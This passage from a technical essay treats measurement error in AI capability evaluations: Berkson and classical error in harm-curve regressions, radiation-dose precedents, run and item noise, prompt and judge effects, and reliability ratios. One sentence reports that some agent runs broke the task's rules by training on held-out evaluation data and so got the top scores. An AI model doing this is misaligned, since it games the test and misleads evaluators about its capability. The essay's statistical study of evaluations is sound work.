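| 5 | 0 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.64 | 8.8 |

Confusing the two sources of error would lead to a bad correction. In the bottom row, the right correction divides 0.64 by 0.8 and recovers the true slope of 0.8. An analyst who treated both errors as classical would calculate a reliability ratio of 100 / (100 + 25 + 100) = 0.44. Dividing by that gives a slope of 1.44, which is 80% too steep.

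More testing by the laboratory would reduce U_lab but not U_user, because attackers would still use different set-ups no matter how well the laboratory knew the average.

### How deployments break the assumptions

Berkson error leaves a straight line unchanged only if the deviations average zero at every assigned score. Attackers who choose their own prompts and tools may do consistently better than the laboratory did. If they all score 10 points above the published score, the slope is still right, but harm at every published score is 8 percentage points higher than the true curve gives. If an analyst fits the line to attack records, the constant α will include this extra harm. An analyst who instead takes the harm curve from another source and reads it at the published score will underestimate harm by that amount.

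The gap may also grow over time. A laboratory typically publishes a score when it releases a model, and attackers can keep improving their harnesses for as long as they use the model. A line fitted to attacks in the first few months would then be too low for attacks a year later.

The fitted slope is wrong if the gap between attackers' capability and the published score depends on the score. Suppose attackers get the published capability from a model that scores 30, but 8 points more from one that scores 70, perhaps because better models make better use of good tools. The gap then rises by 0.2 points per score point, and the fitted slope is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 instead of 0.8. If attackers instead fell 8 points short with the stronger model, the slope would be 0.64. Classical error with λ = 0.8 also gives 0.64, so the analyst couldn't tell from the slope which problem had occurred.

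Skilled attackers probably get more out of a model and are also better at the steps they do themselves, so U and ε rise together. As long as skill is unrelated to which model attackers use, this only adds scatter. But skilled groups may seek out the strongest models, in which case W is related to both terms and the slope is too steep.

Users of the same model can also deviate together, for instance if someone releases a free harness that works especially well with it. With 100 attackers per model, independent deviations of 10 points average out to about 1 point per model, but a shared deviation of 5 points stays at 5. A thousand attack records from ten models may therefore contain little more information about the slope than ten data points would. Stram and colleagues show that such shared errors leave the slope unbiased on average. A test of whether the slope is zero also remains valid.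 However, confidence intervals that ignore the sharing are too narrow. When the slope is positive, the error is often largest in the upper limit, which risk analysts need to judge how bad things could be.

### Radiation doses as a precedent

Radiation researchers have dealt with these problems for longer than most. Wu and colleagues counted about 2,000 papers over two years that analysed the risks of environmental exposures. Only 15 assessed how errors in the exposure estimates affected the results.

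Stram and colleagues illustrate group-assigned doses with inhabited islands contaminated by a nuclear accident. Surveyors measure the radiation at enough places and times to know each island's average, and researchers assign that average to everyone who lives there. Residents' true doses differ from the assigned average depending on where they go and what they do. These differences are Berkson error, which does not bias the slope of a fitted straight line if the surveyors know the averages perfectly.

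Researchers can also estimate a dose for each person. *Risk of lung cancer associated with residential radon exposure in south-west England* estimated each subject's average exposure over 30 years to radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The highest estimates tended to be too high, as classical error implies. The estimated increase in lung cancer risk for every 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air was 8% before correction for error and 12% after, so error had removed about a third of the slope.

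Correcting for dose error changed the risk estimate much less among Ukrainian children exposed to radioactive iodine from Chernobyl. Each child's estimated dose depended on the mass of the thyroid and on its radioactivity, which investigators measured directly. *I-131 Dose Response for Incident Thyroid Cancers in Ukraine* describes the error in the mass as a likely mixture of classical and Berkson error. In *Impact of Uncertainties in Exposure Assessment on Estimates of Thyroid Cancer Risk*, three methods of correction changed the estimated risk by +8%, −11% and −8%. The theory predicts a difference from the radon study in this direction, but the difference is weak evidence because the errors in the Ukrainian doses were modest, so a small change would be unsurprising whatever their type.

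Most of the corrections Wu and colleagues reviewed were also moderate. One exception was a study of thyroid nodules that estimated the effects of radiation from outside and inside the body separately. Correction cut the external estimate by 64% and quadrupled the internal one, with a very wide interval around each.

Studies of uranium miners provide the closest comparison between reconstructed and measured doses, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Few mines monitored radon in the early years, so researchers reconstructed or extrapolated miners' exposures from that period. Studies that include the early years often find a smaller risk per unit of exposure. *Low radon exposures and lung cancer risk*, which combined Czech, French and Canadian miners, found a higher risk than recent studies of Ontario and French miners, and suggested that uncertain early exposures might have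 lowered those studies' estimates. *A discussion on the potential impact of residential radon exposure* casts doubt on this explanation for the Czech results. Among miners in West Bohemia, the extra risk per 100 units of exposure was 1.5 for the whole cohort and 2.3 for a subgroup from after 1952. The paper raises the question of why uncertainty would make estimates of early exposure too high and not sometimes too low.

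Classical error flattens a slope even when the measurements are too low as often as they are too high, so that objection doesn't rule out dilution. But researchers who assign one reconstructed exposure to a whole group of miners introduce at least some Berkson error, which would not flatten the slope. The two Czech estimates may not differ at all, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap (1.0 to 2.1 and 0.9 to 3.8). A cleaner test would estimate the slope twice for the same miners, once with group-assigned doses and once with individually measured doses, and compare the results.

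## Repeated-run experiments: how much scores vary with items and runs

The larger the noise, the more it flattens a fitted harm curve. Evaluators can measure one part of this noise, run noise, by giving a model the same items many times. They have to calculate item noise, because rerunning the same items doesn't measure it.

### What a rerun can and cannot measure

Suppose a test has n pass-or-fail items, and a model solves item i with probability pᵢ. Write p for the average of these probabilities. Then

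p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This is the law of total variance. On the right are the two variances in Miller's formula, the variance between items (σ_b²) and the average variance within an item (σ_w²). The binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), therefore covers item noise and run noise together, and evaluators can calculate it from one run without knowing how the total splits. If they run every item T times and average, the variance of the score becomes

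σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

Extra runs shrink only the second term.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which scores don't vary between runs. Models A and B answer the same 100 true/false questions and repeat their answers on every run, so A always gets 50 right and B always gets 52. But a new sample of 100 questions would typically move each score by 5 points, so B's lead is very weak evidence that it is the better model. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing their confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

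Run noise is hard to estimate from a few overall scores. The standard deviation of five scores is typically off by about a third. Calculating the variance across runs for each item and then averaging over items gives a more precise estimate. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five runs each, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

### Comparing two models on the same items

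A paired comparison looks at the difference between two models' results on each item. Its variance is

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B),

so the more the two models agree about which items are hard, the less item noise remains in the difference. Wang applied this to every pair of models with available item-level results, more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks, and split each pair's noise into its item and run components where there were repeated answers.

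HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much the choice of method matters. The figures are for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
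| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing scores by item removes the error from shared item difficulty, and averaging over repeated runs removes the run noise. Using only one of these methods leaves a large error from the other source.

Wang explains the pattern by assuming that the probabilities pᵢ follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. This distribution is U-shaped, so the model nearly always solves some items and nearly always fails others, with fewer in between. Under this assumption, item noise and run noise each make up half of a single model's variance. If two models have the same pᵢ on every item, the item noise cancels in their difference and the two run variances add to p(1 − p). The standard error of a paired difference is then the same as that of one model's score. This rule fits most of the benchmarks Wang examined.

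Run noise usually exceeded item noise in the paired differences. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs. It was about a sixth as large for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on software tasks. Wang suggests that the same items are hard for different language models because developers train them on similar data by similar methods. Sampling temperature also affects which source of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, although the total noise stayed about the same.

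This result applies to differences between models. The error from item selection does not cancel when an analyst reads a harm curve at one model's score. In a regression across models that all took the same test, a set of items that happens to be hard lowers every model's score. If it lowers them equally, the fitted line shifts sideways but its slope doesn't change.

### Ten runs of the same agent

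An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act in steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent has to fix a reported bug in real software and pass automated tests. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on every task, making 60,000 attempts.

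Each configuration's best and worst scores over ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This range grows with the number of runs, so it overstates how much two runs usually differ. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two randomly chosen runs differ by 1.7 points on average. A 2-point improvement measured from one run of each version may therefore be only random variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true 2-point difference with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

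Those run counts apply only to performance on these 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out item noise. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in the harness used for its training, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The binomial standard error for that score is 2.1 points, and subtracting the run variance leaves about 1.5 points of item noise. Averaging ten runs cuts the run noise to 0.5 points, but the standard error for estimating performance on all tasks of this kind falls only from 2.1 to 1.6 points.

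Given the 12 average scores, Wang's beta rule predicts a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points. The observed figure, averaged in the same way, is also 1.4.

### Why temperature zero does not remove run noise

Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points even at temperature zero, where run noise should in theory disappear. Computers round arithmetic results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. That order can change with the hardware, with how the software divides the work between processors, and with which other requests the server handles at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

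Once two runs differ by one token, the model is working from a different text in each, and the runs can drift further apart. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the model's usual temperature and 56 at temperature zero. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on one task at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file for the code it had to change, while the other searched the whole directory. The first run put its patch in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

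Bjarnason and colleagues say that temperature zero never reduced the variation and sometimes increased it. The evidence for an increase is weak, because a standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value. The effect on the average score is much clearer. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. Miller warned about this kind of change in the average, and it came without any clear reduction in noise.

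### Once in five tries, or five times in five

Repeated runs also show how many tasks an agent solves reliably. DeepSWE-preview could have averaged 34.4% by always solving the same third of the tasks, or by having a 34.4% chance of solving each one. In the first case, five attempts would solve no more tasks than one. In the second, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, so it solved more than a third of the tasks on some attempts but not others.

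Devstral-2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5% in the simpler harness. It solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 49.1% in all five. Across all 12 configurations, the largest gain from allowing five attempts was 24.9 points.

Which of these numbers a risk analyst should use depends on the attack. If an attacker can check whether an exploit worked and easily try again, the result of the model's best attempt is the relevant one. The single-attempt rate is more appropriate when an intruder's first failure would alert the defenders.

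### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC), σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), is another way to report the split. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and on FRAMES, whose questions require information from several documents. They ran most models 64 times per question. On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search, depending on the difficulty level. On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups. Item noise therefore made up the larger part of the variance in single-run scores in nearly every case.

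The ICC limits how much reruns can reduce a score's standard error. With unlimited runs, the standard error falls to √ICC times its single-run value. GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.66 on GAIA's middle level, so rerunning could reduce its standard error by at most 19%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculates this limit for 16 models on 99 coding problems with five runs each. Its fitted distributions put most problems near a 0% or 100% chance of success, the same U shape that Wang assumes.

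An agent can have a higher ICC than another and still be less consistent between runs on the same question. Mustahsan and colleagues report that on GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. They treat a higher ICC as a sign of consistency, and conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent. But their figures imply that the average variance between runs on the same question was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was less predictable on a typical question. Its ICC was higher because its success rate varied far more from question to question than that of GPT-4o, which failed nearly all of them.

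For a fixed number of attempts, they rightly advise using more items with fewer runs each, which always gives a more precise score until the items run out. In their example of 400 attempts, the standard error is 68% smaller with 100 items run four times each than with ten items run 40 times each.

Some studies calculate an ICC across models instead of across tasks. In *Business Arena* (2026), where models run a simulated business, 35.2% of the variation in final results came from differences between repeated runs of the same model, and the average of five runs had a reliability of 0.893. This reliability is close in meaning to λ, whereas the ICC for GAIA does not measure how far apart the models are.

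### Runs that vary more than independent attempts would

The formulas so far treat repeated attempts at an item as independent, like tosses of the same biased coin. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially for agents. Statisticians call the excess overdispersion. Buran and Čadek started from a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. They then let the chance scatter around the predicted value p, with a parameter κ that is smaller when the scatter is larger. The number of successes in T attempts then has the variance

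T p(1 − p) × [1 + (T − 1)/(κ + 1)].

If κ is 4, ten attempts have 2.8 times the binomial variance and carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. The extended model fitted much better on a mathematics competition and on a set of tool-use tasks. It barely changed the ranking of agents, but showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same in computer security. It measures whether AI systems can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, so it is the closest of these studies to a dangerous-capability test. Allowing for overdispersion improved the statistical model's predictive score by 155 units, with a standard error of about 21.

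Neither result proves that the attempts depend on one another. A system may have been trained on code very similar to a test item, and so succeed on all ten attempts when the Rasch model predicts a 60% chance of success on each. The extended model would count this as overdispersion even if the attempts were independent. If a system's success rate drifts from day to day, evaluators should spread their runs over time, but if the system has unusual strengths on particular items, they need more items. Repeating the ten attempts on several days would help distinguish these two causes.

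### Fifty-two identical runs

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task, which was to improve a working program that predicts late flights. They scored each resulting program on a million flights the agent had never seen, by the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They paired three agents (here meaning the harness alone) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings.

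The pairings' average scores spanned a range of 0.0095, which was smaller than the median standard deviation between identical runs, 0.0107. Almost none of the variation between runs came from the scoring, whose standard error was about 0.0005. When two pairings used the same model and each contributed three runs, the weaker one had the higher average in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons. Comparing agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

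These figures leave out ten runs that broke the task's rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those runs produced the seven highest scores of all 312, and including the ten runs would raise the typical standard deviation to 0.0133. Some of the apparent noise between runs can therefore come from an agent occasionally taking a very different approach.

A study of one task cannot measure item noise, and its run noise may be unusual. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four scientific tasks. On the three tasks they pooled, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, even after they excluded runs that had hardly attempted the task. This is a large share, given that the configurations differed in model size, time allowed and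 how much help the instructions gave. Reliability also varied by task. Whether a run cleared a minimum score was nearly always the same across repeated runs when the agent classified DNA sequences, but differed much more often when it estimated the distances of galaxies.

### From these benchmarks to tests of dangerous capabilities

Most of these experiments used coding, mathematics or research tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues used mid-sized open models. These researchers expect run noise to grow as tasks get longer, because early differences have more steps to spread through, but they did not test this. Results from newer agents are mixed. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software faster, the agent GLM-5.2 scored 19.3%, 19.9% and 14.2% in three rounds. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer, and 48 of the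 tasks got the same score every time. The average was about 91%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. A model that scores near the top of the scale has few tasks left that it passes on some runs and fails on others, so low run noise there does not show that noise will be low on a test where the model succeeds half the time.

Dangerous-capability tests often have few items, which makes item noise a more serious problem than run noise. GPT-5's score on the hardest level of GAIA is based on 26 questions, and its 95% confidence interval still went from 28% to 60% after 64 runs of each question. Repeated runs of one configuration also share a prompt and a grading method, so estimates of run noise leave out any variation that other prompts or graders would add.

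Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem to treat the average score as following a bell curve, are inadequate for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model solves none of 40 hacking tasks, for example, the binomial formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model can't do such tasks. Yet a model with a true success rate of 5% would score zero on 13% of such tests. An exact calculation puts the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval at 7.2%, which may be high enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

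Wang accepts that a few very hard items can be enough in extreme cases, because nobody solves them by guessing. One solution to a famous open problem, for example, would be convincing by itself. But a model will probably fail items that hard, and evaluators learn almost nothing from an expected failure. Once a model solves some of them, evaluators need as many items as in any other test to estimate how often it would succeed on others.

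## Factorial experiments: how much scores vary with prompts, temperature and judges

To measure how much a score depends on the prompt, the temperature and the judge, evaluators can use a factorial, or crossed, design. They run every item with every combination of the three, usually several times each.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers. If one passes 80 and the other, which is stricter throughout, passes 70, the choice of judge has a main effect because it changes the overall score. If each passes 75 but they disagree about 20 of the answers, there is no main effect because their averages match. The disagreement is then an interaction between item and judge, written item×judge.

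Evaluators can calculate main effects and interactions from averages. A judge's main effect is the average of that judge's grades minus the overall average. The interaction for one item and one judge is the difference between that item's average under that judge and the value the two main effects predict. These components are uncorrelated by construction, so their variances add up to the total. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the design needs repeated grades for each combination of item and judge, because with only one, an evaluator can't tell an interaction from random variation in grading.

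### From variance components to a standard error

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, works in two steps. A generalizability study estimates the variance components from crossed data. A decision study then uses them to predict the standard error of designs that nobody has run yet. For N items, P prompts, J judges and R repeats at a fixed temperature, the variance of the average score is

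σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(item×prompt)/(NP) + σ²(item×judge)/(NJ) + σ²(prompt×judge)/(PJ) + σ²(residual)/(NPJR),

and its square root is the standard error. The residual contains run noise and any more complicated interactions. Three terms have no N in the denominator: prompt, judge and prompt×judge. Adding items does nothing to them.

In a hypothetical example, a pass counts as 100 points and a fail as 0, and half the grades are passes, so a single grade has a variance of 2,500. Items contribute 900 of this, the item×prompt and item×judge interactions 300 each, and the residual 950. The remaining 50, or 2% of the total, comes from prompts, judges and the prompt×judge interaction, which have standard deviations of 5, 4 and 3 points (25 + 16 + 9 = 50). An ordinary standard error leaves out these last three sources because it is calculated from the spread of grades under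 one prompt and one judge.

| Items | Ordinary standard error | Actual standard error, one prompt and one judge | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true score | Actual standard error, five prompts and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.8 points | 10.5 points | 85% | 6.2 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 7.5 points | 48% | 3.7 points |
| 4,000 | 0.8 points | 7.1 points | 17% | 3.3 points |

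The components that make up 2% of the variance of a single grade make up 45% for a 40-item score and 99% for a 4,000-item score. With 600 grades, scoring 40 items under every combination of five prompts and three judges gives a standard error of 6.2 points, while scoring 600 items once each gives 7.4 points.

These figures apply to a single model's score. When two models are compared on the same items, with the same prompts and judges, the main effects of prompts and judges cancel, as does item difficulty. The remaining error comes from run noise and from interactions with the model, such as a judge's leniency towards one model's style of answer.

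### Three judges and 141 answers

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a factorial experiment on safety grading. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judged whether 141 answers from AI systems, covering 12 kinds of hazard, were safe. Each judge graded every answer eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 grades. The answers stayed fixed, so "prompt" and "temperature" here refer to the judge's settings, not those of the model under test.

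The judges rated 94.2% of the answers safe. Disagreement between judges over particular items (the item×judge interaction) accounted for 44% of the variance of a single grade, the residual for 28%, and differences between items for 18%. All other sources, including prompt wording and temperature, together accounted for the remaining 10%.

The shares are quite different for the final average, which is the number an evaluator reports. The judges' overall strictness accounts for 43.8% of its variance, items for 20.8%, item×judge for 16.7%, prompt×judge for 12.4%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Messing's figures imply that strictness makes up less than 1% of the variance of a single grade in the same data. Its share is larger in the final average because differences in strictness average out over only three judges, whereas item×judge disagreement averages out over 423 pairs of item and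 judge.

If the evaluator treats these three judges as given, the standard error is 1.4 points. Counting the choice of judges as a source of error would raise it to just under 2. The decision study also predicts that doubling the number of items would cut the variance by 38.7%, and so the standard error by about a fifth. Adding five repeats would cut the variance by less than 0.1%. Using one judge instead of three would raise the variance by 106% and the standard error by 44%.

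Messing compared sets of three judges to check whether Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest kind of model Anthropic sells, caused most of the disagreement. The item×judge component made up 60.6% of the variance for three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), 28.3% for three open-weight models, and 23.8% for the original three. Stronger judges disagreed more, so a weak judge isn't the explanation. However, the original trio's share was 44% in the main analysis, which suggests that neither figure should be applied to another test. The share also depends on the scale. It rises from 44% to 87% if the analysis uses log-odds instead of probabilities, because nearly all the answers passed.

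Judges disagreed less in a second test, where they rated 150 texts for political ideology on a five-point scale. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 12.8% of the variance, the judges' main effect for 1.7%, prompt wording for 0.5%, and temperature for less than 0.01%. Across the two tests, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what an evaluator would normally report.

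### Multiple-choice questions, interval coverage and cost

MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing varied the prompt given to the tested model. Across 200 questions and three models, 43% of the variance came from differences in question difficulty within a subject, 21% from particular models being good or bad at particular questions, and 20% from chance in the models' answers. The main effect of prompt wording accounted for under 1%. Reallocating the same number of calls based on a decision study roughly halved the estimation error, measured against the answer key.

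Messing tested confidence intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. As the sample grew, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often, for the reason the hypothetical table illustrates, while corrected intervals still contained it 95% of the time. But where prompt effects were small for two of the three models tested, ordinary intervals still contained the true value 93% of the time. With only three prompts, the corrected intervals contain it just 80% to 90% of the time, unless the evaluator widens them by simulating new data from the fitted model.

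A full crossed experiment took about 54,000 calls. Messing recommends starting with a pilot of 30 items, two prompts and three repeats. The pilot takes 180 calls, costs less than a dollar and is enough to identify the largest component. A design with three prompts and five repeats costs about $16 and gives usable estimates of the components, except for item×judge disagreement. Estimating that disagreement requires a second judge on at least some items.

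In Messing's simulations, the decision study picked the most effective improvement 98% of the time. Projections were much less accurate when they reused one model's variance components for another. A projection from a low-noise frontier model to a noisier, cheaper one was off by 55% to 59%, and the reverse projection by 127% to 154%. The recommended improvement was still wrong in only 9% to 13% of cases. An evaluator can therefore use a design based on another model's pilot, but needs a new pilot to estimate the error bars accurately.

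### Studies that found large prompt effects

Other researchers have found that prompts affect scores a great deal. Messing cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who reported that changing only a prompt's formatting could move accuracy by up to 76 points. That is the largest difference they reported, not a typical one, and it comes from models released in 2023 or earlier.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It used 15 kinds of edits that keep a question's meaning, such as adding typos, splitting words, putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, adding a persona, and paraphrasing. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

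| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −3.2 | about 0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | −5.5 | about 0 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.4 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | −2.0 | −6.4 | −0.9 | +1.1 |

Combining changes lowered scores far more than any single change did. Pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on MMLU by up to about 45%. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These ranking changes are less serious than the rate suggests, because three of the models had average scores within 2 points of one another, and one swap anywhere in the ranking counts as a change.

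Romanou and colleagues also attribute about half of the variance in most open-weight models' answers to the prompt, and more than a quarter in the commercial models'. Messing's figure for MMLU was under 1%. Most of this gap arises because Messing's figure covers only the main effect of the prompt, while Romanou and colleagues count every change in an item's grade from one prompt to another, which combines the main effect with the item×prompt interaction. If a typo makes a model fail ten questions it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the score stays the same, but Romanou and colleagues would count all 20 changes as prompt variance.

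The drops in the table confirm that the main effect is small by this measure. If it made up half of a variance of 2,500, the standard deviation of scores between prompts would be 35 points, but the actual differences are a few points. A standard deviation of 5 points would make up 1% of the variance, about what Messing found. Even so, the standard error of any test that used a single prompt would be at least 5 points, whereas the item×prompt effect mostly averages out over a long test.

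The commercial models' share is also an upper bound. Romanou and colleagues ran each question once per prompt and assumed that a rerun would give the same answer. This assumption is reasonable for the open-weight models, which they graded by the probability each model assigned to the listed answers. The commercial models had to write out a letter, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that such output varies between runs even at temperature zero. Some of that variation is therefore counted as prompt sensitivity.

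Part of the disagreement is real and depends on how much the prompts differed. Messing used a language model to reword prompts while keeping the task and output format the same, and treats the resulting estimate as a lower bound. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases by a language model also lowered scores only slightly, except for GPT-5. Typos and padding lowered scores more.

The scoring method may also affect the results. Padding lowered the open-weight models' scores and barely changed the commercial models' scores, but no model was scored both ways, so the difference could come from the models or the scoring. It isn't clear that newer or larger models avoid these losses. Typos and spacing changes lowered Llama 3.1's score by 4.3 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.4 at 70 billion, and GPT-5 lost more than either. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points from the most harmful word-level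 changes, and still lost 2.4 when asked to reason step by step.

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (2026) reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a prompt that raises scores on a knowledge test will also raise them on a test of hacking or biology.

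### Random draws and deliberate choices

Dividing the prompt variance by P makes sense only if the prompts resemble random draws from the population of interest. Messing requires that the evaluator have no reason to expect one variant to do systematically better than another. Paraphrases nearly meet this condition, but typos don't, because they tend to lower scores. The average score for a mixture of clean and misspelled prompts therefore depends on the proportion of each that the evaluator chose. Such a mixture is useful only if it matches how people will write to the model.

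Messing treats items, prompt wordings and repeats as random, and temperature, the model and the scoring method as choices. An evaluator picks a temperature of 0.7 rather than drawing it by chance from a population of temperatures. For each choice, the evaluator should report the score at every setting, or at least how much it varies between them. Access to tools is also a choice. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, removing tools lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on MatSciBench from 74% to 38%, so the average of 56% would not describe the model's performance either with or without tools.

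Judges are harder to classify as random or fixed. Stanford AIMS Lab treats them as random draws, like human examiners from a large pool. Messing treats the choice of judge as fixed but recommends averaging over several. GPT-4o's strictness causes error if X means the share of answers that are really dangerous, but not if X means the score that GPT-4o would award, because its strictness is then part of X. Averaging over judges removes only the part of this error that they don't share.

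Three judges are also too few to measure how much judges differ. Even if they were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges would run from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With five prompts, the interval for the standard deviation between prompts would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Messing's 43.8% for strictness is therefore rough, although relying on a single judge clearly adds error.

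A risk analyst can separate the two kinds of variation in the same way. For the ransomware group, the analyst would estimate the chance of a successful attack for each harness the group could plausibly have, and use the random components to put an interval around each estimate.

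## Comparisons across many models: how reliable scores are as predictors

The reliability ratio λ depends on the error variance and the variance of true capability, and an analyst can easily get both wrong. The error variance should leave out anything that affects every model alike. The variance of true capability should describe the models in the regression, which may be much more similar to one another than AI models in general.

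### Error that every model shares

Suppose all the models in a regression take the same test. The score of model i is then

Wᵢ = Xᵢ + S + Vᵢ,

where S is an error common to all the models and Vᵢ is an error specific to one of them. A draw of unusually hard items contributes to S, and so do an awkward prompt and a strict judge. Run noise belongs in Vᵢ, together with a model's luck in meeting items or prompts that happen to suit it.

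S is the same number for every model, so it adds nothing to the variance of the scores or to their covariance with harm. The fitted slope tends to

β × var(X) / (var(X) + var(V)).

S changes only the intercept. In the running example, if hard items lower every score by 5 points and there is no other error, the fitted line lies 5 points too far to the left. Its forecasts are correct for new models tested on the same items, but for a model that scores 80 on a more typical set of items, it gives 68% instead of 64%.

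An analyst can estimate var(V) from a paired comparison. S cancels in the difference, which leaves an error of V_A − V_B with a variance of 2 var(V), so var(V) is half the squared standard error of the paired difference. On HumanEval, Wang's standard error for a paired difference with one run was about 4 points, so var(V) is about 8 and its square root is 2.8 points. The ordinary standard error of a single score on that test is 3.9 points.

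Wang's rule of thumb was that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's score. If so, half of the ordinary error variance is shared between models. The earlier λ of 0.62, for a 40-task test and models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10, was calculated as if none of the error were shared. If the models all took the same 40 tasks, λ would be 0.76 under Wang's rule. The rule assumes that the same items are hard for all the models, so it is less reliable for a varied set, such as one that mixes general-purpose models with models trained specifically for hacking.

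Errors are shared across models only if evaluators test every model the same way. Scores collected from developers' own announcements each come from a different prompt and harness. If the choice of prompt shifts scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, var(V) rises by 25 and λ in the 40-task example falls from 0.76 to 0.64.

### The spread of the models

The table shows λ for two levels of model-specific noise.

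| Standard deviation of true scores | λ with noise of 5 points | λ with noise of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 points | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A benchmark with a λ of 0.8 across a broad range of models can have a λ of only 0.26 among frontier models whose true scores differ by a few points. The fitted slope among those frontier models would be 0.21 instead of 0.8, and an analyst might conclude that capability hardly matters at that level. Raising λ back to 0.8 for them would require cutting the noise to 1.5 points, which takes about eleven times as many items.

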